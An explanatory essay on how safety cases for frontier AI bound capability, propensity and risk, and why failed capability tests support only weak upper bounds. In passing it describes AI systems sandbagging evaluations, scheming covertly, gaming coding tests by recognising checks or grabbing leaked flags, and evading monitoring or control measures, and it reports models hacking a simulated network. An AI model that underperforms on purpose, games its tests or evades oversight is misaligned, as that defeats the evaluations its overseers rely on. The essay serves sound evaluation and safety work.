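# Upper and lower bounds in safety cases for AI systems: which claims the evidence can support

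## What does it mean for a safety claim to be a bound?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, healthcare providers and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it too. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, dates mostly from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research agenda on them.

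Most claims in a safety case are bounds. An upper bound is a claim that a quantity is no greater than a stated value, such as that the model completes no more than 5% of a set of hacking tasks. A lower bound is a claim that a quantity is no smaller than a stated value, such as that the monitoring software catches at least 99% of attempts to steal data. The overall conclusion is usually an upper bound on risk. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a much stricter threshold, requiring that the system have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Both numbers are illustrative, but for a one-year deployment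 they differ by a factor of ten thousand, so evidence that easily satisfies the first could fall far short of the second.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-part scheme that many safety cases follow. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results. An argument is the rule for inferring a claim from the evidence or from smaller claims.

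Safety engineers also add defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim may fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) compares defeaters to the hazards of a physical system, because engineers have to search for both. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to justify the confidence placed in the claim, though the claim may still be true.

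In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and some situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to do that much damage, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Because the harm requires both abilities, an upper bound on either is enough. The evidence for the bound is the model's scores on proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for a dangerous real-world one.

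Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months searching this case for defeaters. They found a rebutting defeater in the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. The update caused this harm without any concealment, because it went through a privileged channel and ordinary checks missed it. This contradicts DeepMind's premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which had made top-human stealth look necessary. They also found an undercutting defeater, which was that DeepMind had not shown that the model did its best on the tests. If the model was sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperformed, its low scores would be weak evidence of inability.

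The reviewers rated the stealth results as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not robustly show top-human stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual deployment. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting defeaters, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one of its examples, and this is probably the most common defeater for upper bounds. An open defeater does not by itself make a safety case fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a frontier AI safety case and uses open defeaters to mark where it needs more evidence or argument. It also lists a doubt that no further evidence or argument could remove: employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they continue to use AI agents.

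Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument. They complain that writers on AI safety cases concentrate on testing the finished model. There is a reason for this focus, though it does not fully answer the complaint. The designer of an engine part works to a specification that already contains many of the limits a safety case will need, but developers of large AI models, as Lee and colleagues put it, discover capabilities after training, so somebody has to establish the limits then.

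### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. In a control argument, they claim that it could not cause one given control measures such as monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the system could cause a catastrophe but claim that it will not, because it robustly behaves as intended. In a deference argument, they rely on AI advisers that judge the system safe and are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

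Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in that order as systems grow more powerful. The families differ in what they bound. Inability and control arguments both set an upper bound on what a system can do. A control argument conservatively assumes that some models and users will pursue the best harmful strategy they have, so it doesn't rely on the model's good intentions. A trustworthiness argument sets an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves. A deference argument needs a lower bound on how reliable the AI advisers are. Inability arguments also need a lower bound, because the people who look for dangerous strategies for the developer must be about as good at it as the users who will look for them later. Clymer and colleagues think this may be hard to justify.

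### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is the best performance a system can reach on a task under any elicitation method in a stated set. Elicitation covers the prompting, tools, scaffolding (software around the model), computing budget and training that people use to bring out a capability. This definition is close to what Harding and Sharadin (2024) call the orthodox analysis in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On that analysis, a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of conditions. They suspect that most practitioners think this way, but they object because a model told to answer 57 to every question would get 23 + 34 right without adding anything. They prefer to say that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

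The orthodox version has some merit for safety purposes. Harding and Sharadin themselves note that a single situation in which a model exercises a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern. But their objection does show that the set of methods needs some limits. If a prompt may contain the complete recipe for a toxin, any model that can copy text will score full marks, so the test measures nothing of interest.

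Propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way, in a stated range of situations, when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes informally between what a system can do (its capability) and what it "tends to do" (its propensity). Dangerous propensities, such as sabotaging code, need an upper bound, while others need a lower bound too. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model task success as rising steadily with capability, but as highest within a band of propensity and lower on either side. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with 50% probability and $500 with 1% probability. The second option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so a very cautious model and a very reckless one both choose badly. A medical assistant would similarly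 do badly if it never refused requests or always refused them.

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, for a stated deployment and period. The EU's AI Act also defines risk by probability and severity. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code for AI providers covers the most advanced models (Future of Life Institute's online copy). Its signatories commit to justifying their criteria for when a risk is acceptable. Capability is only one input to that judgement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must also examine a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and its affordances, roughly what its surroundings allow it to do.

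A safety claim always needs an upper bound on risk, and that bound is meaningless until someone specifies how severe a harm must be to count. The DeepMind case included a claim that "severe harm" would be absent but no definition of the term, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues supplied one: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Quantities that measure protection need lower bounds instead. Suppose attackers make at most 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a system and the monitor stops at least 95% of them. Then at most 50 get through. The 95% has to be a lower bound because harm depends on the share of attempts the monitor misses, and a monitor that stops at least 95% misses at most 5%. If a developer has shown only that the monitor stops at most 95%, it might stop none, and all 1,000 attempts could get through.

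### One success, and every method

The definition of capability fits into one line. Write E for the set of elicitation methods and S(e) for the model's score on the task under method e. Then

C(E) = max over e in E of S(e).

Suppose testers try three prompts on a set of laboratory questions and the model scores 12%, 31% and 8%. They now know that C(E) is at least 31%, since a maximum cannot be smaller than any of its members. They do not know that it is at most 31%, or even at most 90%. To prove "at most c" they need S(e) ≤ c for every e in E, including all the methods nobody ran. (Strictly speaking, each score comes from a sample of questions, so even the 31% has some sampling error in it. Testers who run a hundred prompts and report the best result will tend to overstate the floor a little.)

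One working prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot means showing that every prompt fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 fragments, even before counting tools or further training. Nobody can test them all, so a claim that covers all of them needs some reason to think that the untested methods do no better than the tested ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

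The maximum therefore depends on which methods E includes. Adding methods can raise it or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. A lower bound that testers establish with a few methods therefore still holds when users have those methods and more, but an upper bound may not. The people who will use or misuse a system nearly always have methods that its developer did not try. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of offensive AI, points out that providers' own evaluations measure what their prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget elicited, and that a third party with more computing power or a better scaffold can exceed the result.

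The claim also has to specify which system is being scored. The reviewers of the DeepMind case could not tell whether the claim covered the bare language model or the model together with its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. Harding and Sharadin treat the bare model as the thing being scored and count nearly everything else as test conditions, though they allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold in effect makes a new model. Either convention can work, but if a developer sets an upper bound for the bare model and then deploys it with a browser and a code interpreter, the bound does not cover the deployed system.

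Propensity is an average over a range of situations, while capability is a maximum over methods. One bad act in testing proves that the rate of bad acts is above zero but may barely change the estimate of that rate. Because capability is a maximum, one success at a dangerous task can raise its estimate to the level that success demonstrates. An attacker may be looking for exactly the rare failure that hardly affects the average, so a low propensity in ordinary use does not imply a low capability for harm.

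### Certain, statistical and conditional bounds

A developer can support the claim "This assistant leaks a customer's private data in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations" in several ways. If the assistant has no access to private data, the bound is as certain as the description of the system. More often, the developer draws a random sample of conversations, counts the leaks and computes a confidence bound. This is a limit on an unknown rate, produced by a method that is wrong no more than a stated share of the time, commonly 5%. If the sample comes from last month's customers but the claim is about next month's, the bound is conditional on the assumption that the two groups behave alike. Most real claims rest on both a sample and an assumption. The 5% accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for the chance that the assumption is false.

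Readers can easily confuse these numbers with the level of confidence in the argument for a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates this confidence from the probability inside the claim, using the example of a forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the forecast, and that figure describes the forecasting process, not the weather. Similarly, a developer can make a very strong claim, such as "the system poses no cyber risk", but few people will have much confidence in it. The developer can better defend a weaker claim, that the probability of a loss above some amount is no more than Z%. This weaker claim is a numerical bound, and it is usually more useful because a decision-maker can compare the number with a threshold.

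Bounds in this field are usually conditional. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most commonly consist of conditional claims with empirical support. Conditions are not a problem when the developer states them and someone checks that they still hold. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for a stated amount of additional training. Once actual progress exceeds those allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case. Lee and colleagues also found a weakness in comparative claims, of the form "no more dangerous than the previous version". These claims bound only the difference between two systems, and many of the studies did not report how safe the older system was, so any uncertainty about its safety carries over to the new one.

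### Other meanings of "upper bound"

Some people who discuss AI safety cases also use "upper bound" and "lower bound" to describe safety measures. They call a set of measures an "upper bound" if it would surely suffice, whether or not anyone knows how to carry it out. For example, someone might propose a complete understanding of everything a model represents internally, and someone else might object that this would still not reveal its plans. A "lower bound" is a measure that is needed but may not suffice. A possible example is the ability to catch any single catastrophic action, which may not be enough because a model might do its damage through many steps that each look harmless. The two bounds are on the amount of protection that would be enough. This usage helps people debate whether a measure would suffice before anyone has worked out how to build it, but this kind of "upper bound"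 is not a limit on what a model can do.

Evaluators use "upper bound" in another sense. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends finding the "upper bound" that AI agents can achieve, meaning their best performance under favourable conditions. This is C(E) in the formula. Testers try to reach it by putting more effort into elicitation, and every result they get is a lower bound on it.

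With bounds understood as limits on a quantity, the main types of claim in a safety case need the following directions.

| Type of claim | Quantity | Bound that safety needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the system cannot cause the harm | Capability, over every method that users or the system could apply | Upper |
| Control: it cannot get past the measures around it | Capability to evade those measures | Upper |
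| Trustworthiness: it could cause the harm but will not | Propensity for the harmful behaviour | Upper |
| Behaviour that does damage in excess and in deficiency, such as caution | Propensity | Upper and lower |
| Deference: AI advisers judge the system safe | Reliability of the advisers | Lower |
| A safeguard works | Share of harmful attempts it stops | Lower |
| The testers searched hard enough | Their skill compared with that of real attackers | Lower |
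| The system is no more dangerous than its predecessor | Increase in risk over the predecessor | Upper, with a separate upper bound on the predecessor's risk |
| The deployment is acceptably safe | Risk | Upper |

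## What does a capability test establish?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out the best a model can do. More training, new scaffolding or a new way of interacting with the model might turn any failure into a success. They don't think more thorough testing would fix this as long as people measure capability by observing behaviour.

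Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't show that a model can't do the whole task. Models learn from the material in their prompts, so one that narrowly fails every part might pick up what it lacks while doing the task.

An older example is CyberSecEval 2, which tested whether models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In the first results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (errors that let a program write past the memory set aside for it). Google's Project Naptime then put new scaffolding around the same model, which exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. As an upper bound, the original 5% would have been too low by a factor of 14, even for a single attempt.

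This example shows that a test can miss most of what a model can do, but not that every test does. Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure is not strong evidence of inability "on its own", and they allow that tests could in principle rule out misuse if testers were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, uses some benchmarks as rough upper bounds. What a test can establish therefore depends heavily on how much scores still change when testers alter the setup, and there is good evidence on that from 2026.

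### The same model in different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games in which an AI agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, now reports scores under two setups, described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both for two other models.

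| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher in the adapted setup, where its best run cost about $19,000, than in the standard setup, where its best run cost about $26,000. On the games it solved under both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the adapted one. Testers therefore can't treat high spending as proof that they elicited a model well. The setup also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. Across the six effort levels that ARC Prize ran, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted one.

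OpenAI had complained about the official setup before. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in that setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low score to software that discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra suggest that the complaint was fair.

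ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it allows like-for-like comparisons between companies, which is a sensible aim for a leaderboard. For a safety case, the adapted score is more relevant, since OpenAI says its products preserve reasoning in the same way. The 62.7% is still a correct lower bound on what GPT-6 Astra can do, and is misleading only if read as an upper bound.

### How scores rise with computing budget

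Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. The UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Before November 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed results much, because models got stuck early.

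Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the institute doubled the token budget. In the institute's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a little over 5 points per doubling. Testers cannot tell from such a curve where it will flatten. An attacker could also afford the extra computing, since runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

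*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the token budget at which scores stop rising. It used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a solver proves a successful hack by retrieving a hidden string. All ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, which the paper defines as gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. On a simulated 32-step network attack called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

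A low token budget tends to cut off the longest tasks. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled human would take. The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on less than 30 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. This horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The effect of budget on long tasks is a problem for inability arguments, because those tasks are probably the closest to a real attack.

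The AI Security Institute has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for some of its time-horizon estimates, because without it models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The institute acknowledges that the capped estimates understate what the models can do, but a reader who sees only the headline number could easily miss this.

More computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. That plateau wasn't a ceiling, because results rose by 14 points when the researchers let models submit several answers and counted the best. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat a weak response to extra computing as a property of their test procedure, and don't rule out larger gains with other tools or scaffolds.

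I think the evidence mostly favours Barnett and Thiergart here, though a curve is much more informative than a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, testers know they have not found the maximum. If it is flat, they have at least ruled out one easy way of beating their result.

### How a score can overstate capability

Barnett and Thiergart also say that a successful test "conclusively establishes" a capability. This is true of the task the model performed. But test scores are usually used to support a broader claim, such as that the model can solve new problems of the same kind, and a score can overstate that ability for several reasons.

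The simplest is that the model has already seen the answers. Suppose 20% of a test's questions leaked into the training data, and the model gets all of those right and 25% of the others. It will score 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%, although its success rate on new questions is 25%. To reduce this risk, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on task sets that the organisers keep wholly or partly private.

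A model can also pass a test by cheating. If a coding test is scored by running checks on a program, the model might write code that recognises those checks and returns the expected outputs. In a hacking exercise, it might find the hidden string in a file the testers forgot to remove. The score is then weak evidence of the skill in question, so testers need to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones. Those records may also reveal a different capability, such as breaking into the scoring system instead of solving the exercise.

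A less obvious problem is that selecting the highest-scoring prompt inflates the result. If 100 prompts each gave the model a 30% chance of answering any question correctly, the best of them would score a little over 40% on a 100-question test by chance alone. Testers who reported that score would overstate the lower bound by more than ten points. They can avoid this by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and measuring it on another.

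Picking the best of several attempts at the same task is different, because sometimes the user can do it too. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked, so 64% is that attacker's actual chance of success. For the same reason, Naptime's 100% over several attempts is a fair lower bound for exploiting software. But someone who asks for a chemical procedure and gets 20 different ones can't tell from the text which one is right.

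McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps. They let models resubmit answers up to 999 times and gave credit if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission added 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when it didn't. Even the smaller gain depends on someone picking out the correct answer afterwards. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

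Repeated attempts also give a faulty grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a model that submits 50 wrong answers will have at least one accepted about 40% of the time.

Test results are also subject to sampling noise. If a model succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 78%, because a model with a lower rate would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. If it succeeds once in 12 runs, the same method gives a lower bound of only 0.4%. McFadyen and colleagues guard against lucky successes by counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable enough.

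### From the test to the world

Even an honest, repeatable success on a test is only a success at a proxy for the real task. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from it. The model may do worse in real conditions because they are harder than the test, or better because they allow approaches that the testers never thought of.

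One example is the hacking test in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network is closer to a real target than the many hacking exercises that contain a deliberately planted flaw, because it had no planted route in and its design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

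Thesis9 also lists how the test differed from a real attack. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for measuring capability but means that the bound covers the model and not the public product. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is weak evidence about companies whose security staff might notice an intruder. A setup error also gave the model a head start. This is the most serious of the three differences for the lower bound itself, because a model that needs the head start may not be able to do the whole task. The 78% figure for 12 successes in 12 runs applies only to attacks under these conditions. Thesis9 reasonably concludes that the test doesn't show that just anyone could use the public version to break into a real company.

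The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize, which created the test, likewise cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Uses of a sound lower bound

A lower bound can defeat a claim of inability outright. If a developer claims that a model cannot break into any corporate network without human help, the Zero Energy result is a serious rebutting defeater, and the developer would have to narrow the claim, perhaps to networks with active defenders. The narrower claim would need other evidence, because a test without defenders does not support it.

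A capability test can also justify precautions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The model's success against an undefended network every time is enough to justify that response, without proof that it could beat a defended one. Barnett and Thiergart say that security measures must at least guard against the capabilities a model has demonstrated, and should go further by some unknown amount.

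Developers can build this into a rule that requires new safeguards once a model reaches a stated score. It makes sense to act on a success even when some doubt remains, because an inflated score leads to some unnecessary precautions, while an understated one leaves a dangerous model without safeguards. The rule also has to specify the test conditions. Suppose the trigger is 20% on a set of hacking tasks. The model in the institute's illustration, with 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, would reach the trigger only on the larger budget. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act, but a developer who tests on the small budget will place that point too late.

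## When does failing a test support a claim of inability?

A developer who wants an upper bound has to combine a failed test with assumptions about everything the test left out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out those assumptions for the argument that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards (measures such as refusal training that block harmful use). The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

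### From the top claim to a test score

The argument starts from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state this in words because they don't think anyone can yet reliably check a numerical risk threshold. The developer then divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. These measures may limit the damage, but they don't bound what the model can do. The safety case therefore infers inability from failed tests only for conventional attacks.

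In that branch, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This attacker might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer claims that the system cannot raise such a person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. At this step, the developer assumes that the list omits no easier scenario that would cause unacceptable harm. Developers will struggle to check this because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

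The developer then chooses proxy tasks, here two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. To conclude from the model's failure on these exercises that it cannot help attack a power station, the developer has to assume that a model able to help would have passed them. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives developers a reason to pick exercises their model does badly on, and recommend that outsiders check the choice.

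Each set of exercises also needs a score threshold, which is roughly what an apprentice would score without AI. The assumption is that a model that scores below this threshold is of little use to a non-expert. Developers can check this assumption by giving the exercises to real apprentices and non-experts, though volunteers may be less determined than criminals.

An evaluation can have the model work alone, work with occasional hints from a person, or assist people who do the exercises themselves. The choice of setup matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting with the model. The developer has to assume that the tested setups include the one that works best for attackers.

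The test result comes only after that, such as a score below apprentice level on the vulnerability exercises. The developer must then add a side-claim that neither weak effort by the testers nor sandbagging by the model led to under-elicitation. According to Goemans and colleagues, testers have done enough if they match what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably manage. For the most capable attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain. This stopping rule is sensible, but gains from one kind of method can shrink shortly before someone finds a better kind.

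A chain of assumptions this long weakens the conclusion even if each one is plausible. Barrett and colleagues calculated the effect for a seven-part fragment of the template. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a developer needs to be 99.3% confident in every part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them, so a developer with a second line of evidence for the same claim could be more confident.

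### Testing the easiest harmful scenario

Nobody can test every attack, so under the template developers test the ones that require the least skill. If the model fails at those, it should fail at harder ones too. This holds as long as any model that could carry out the harder attack could also carry out the easier one. That is true if the tested task is a necessary part of every harmful attack, or if it is easier in every respect that matters to the model.

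A necessary task is the safer choice because every route to the harm goes through it, so a model that can't do it can't cause the harm, whatever else it can do. But many steps have alternatives. An attacker who can't exploit a software flaw might trick an employee into giving up a password, so failure at exploitation supports a claim of inability only if the testers have also covered deception. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how much AI helps human users. One warned that researchers have to limit the pathways they study to make a study feasible, and that finding no effect on one pathway doesn't rule out an effect on the others.

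A necessary step also stops supporting an inability argument once models can do it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. An inability argument about that harm can hardly rely on protocol-writing any more. It has to rely on a later step, such as the laboratory work, and it has no support if models pass the tests for every step.

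Showing that a task is easier is more difficult, because what is easy for people is a poor guide to what is easy for models. Barnett and Thiergart note that models may have very different cognitive abilities from humans because they learn differently and from far more material. A model might fail a puzzle that apprentices solve quickly, yet write working attack code for a common type of server because its training data contained many similar examples.

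The template also treats the least skilled attackers as the easiest to help. This may be wrong, since novices may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The company did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so other differences between the teams may explain the pattern.

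*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run by the research organisation RAND for the AI Security Institute, that did assign people at random and found the reverse. On the easiest series of attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically skilled participants, though few of the trial's estimates were statistically significant.

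It is unclear whether models help novices or experts more, so a failure to help novices is weak evidence that a model cannot help experts. Developers could run separate trials with experts, but METR (2026) points out that these are harder to organise, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

### Leaving a margin for missed elicitation

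Goemans and colleagues' main remedy for missed elicitation is a conservative threshold. If the threshold is low enough, the model can be somewhat better than its score and still be safe. Write S for the best score the testers obtained, g for the most that attackers could add with better methods, and D for the score at which the model becomes dangerously useful. The model's capability in attackers' hands is then at most S + g, and the claim of inability holds if

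S + g < D.

In practice, the developer sets the threshold at D − g and requires S to fall below it.

Suppose that apprentices score 50% on the exploitation exercises, and the developer uses this score as D. Outside programmers have improved the developer's earlier models by at most 15 points, so the developer allows for a gain of 20 points and sets the threshold at 30%. The new model scores 22%, which is below the threshold, so it passes. Six months later, hobbyists publish a scaffold that raises the model's score to 38%. The testers had missed 16 points of capability, but this is within the 20-point margin, so the claim is still true. Then someone publishes better agent software, which raises the score to 55%. The claim is now false, although the model hasn't changed and the testers scored it correctly.

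The margin can also fail because D was set too high. A non-expert may be able to do as well as an apprentice with help from a model that scores 35% on its own. The danger level would then be 35%, and the model had already passed that with the hobbyists' scaffold.

The weak point in the calculation is g. A developer can estimate it from past gains, but past gains don't limit future ones, and an allowance of 20 points would have been too small for both Project Naptime (66 points) and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (37 points). An attacker could also use up the 20 points without better methods. At the rate in the AI Security Institute's illustration, a little over 5 points per doubling of the token budget, this would take 16 times as many tokens as the testers used.

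A developer could choose a larger margin g, but with D at 50%, a margin of 50 points puts the threshold at zero and no model can pass. The margin therefore works best for models that are far from dangerous. The AI Security Institute similarly considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. In the example, models scoring 5% and 29% would both pass, but the second would deserve much less trust. For more capable systems, the institute expects developers to need further arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse.

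### Testers against attackers

For misuse, the set of elicitation methods doesn't have to include everything that anyone could ever do to a model. Only the methods available to attackers matter. Write A for those methods and T for the methods the testers tried. If T includes everything in A, then

C(A) ≤ C(T),

because extra methods cannot lower the maximum. The testers know C(T), apart from sampling error, since it is their own best score. The same score that is only a lower bound on what the model can do under all methods is then an upper bound on what attackers can get from it.

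T never includes all of A, but it is enough for the testers' best method to work at least as well as the best one that attackers will find. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this condition. They suggest that testers could gain an advantage from access that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. Signatories to the EU's code for AI providers must similarly use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company can follow this rule in good faith without knowing whether it has succeeded, because attackers rarely publish their methods.

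Even a test team that is more skilled than any single attacker may miss a method that attackers will find. Suppose that a dangerous method exists and that each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A test team that searches as effectively as 100 attackers combined has about a 10% chance of finding it. If 10,000 attackers search independently, at least one of them will almost certainly find it and can then share it with the rest. Testers therefore have to match the best result that any attacker will achieve during the whole period for which the claim is supposed to hold.

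Well-funded states are the hardest attackers for testers to match. The template's top tier of attacker spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation, and may have private collections of software vulnerabilities that would make better training data than anything the testers have. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. They add that states' abilities are classified, so testers don't know what standard to meet.

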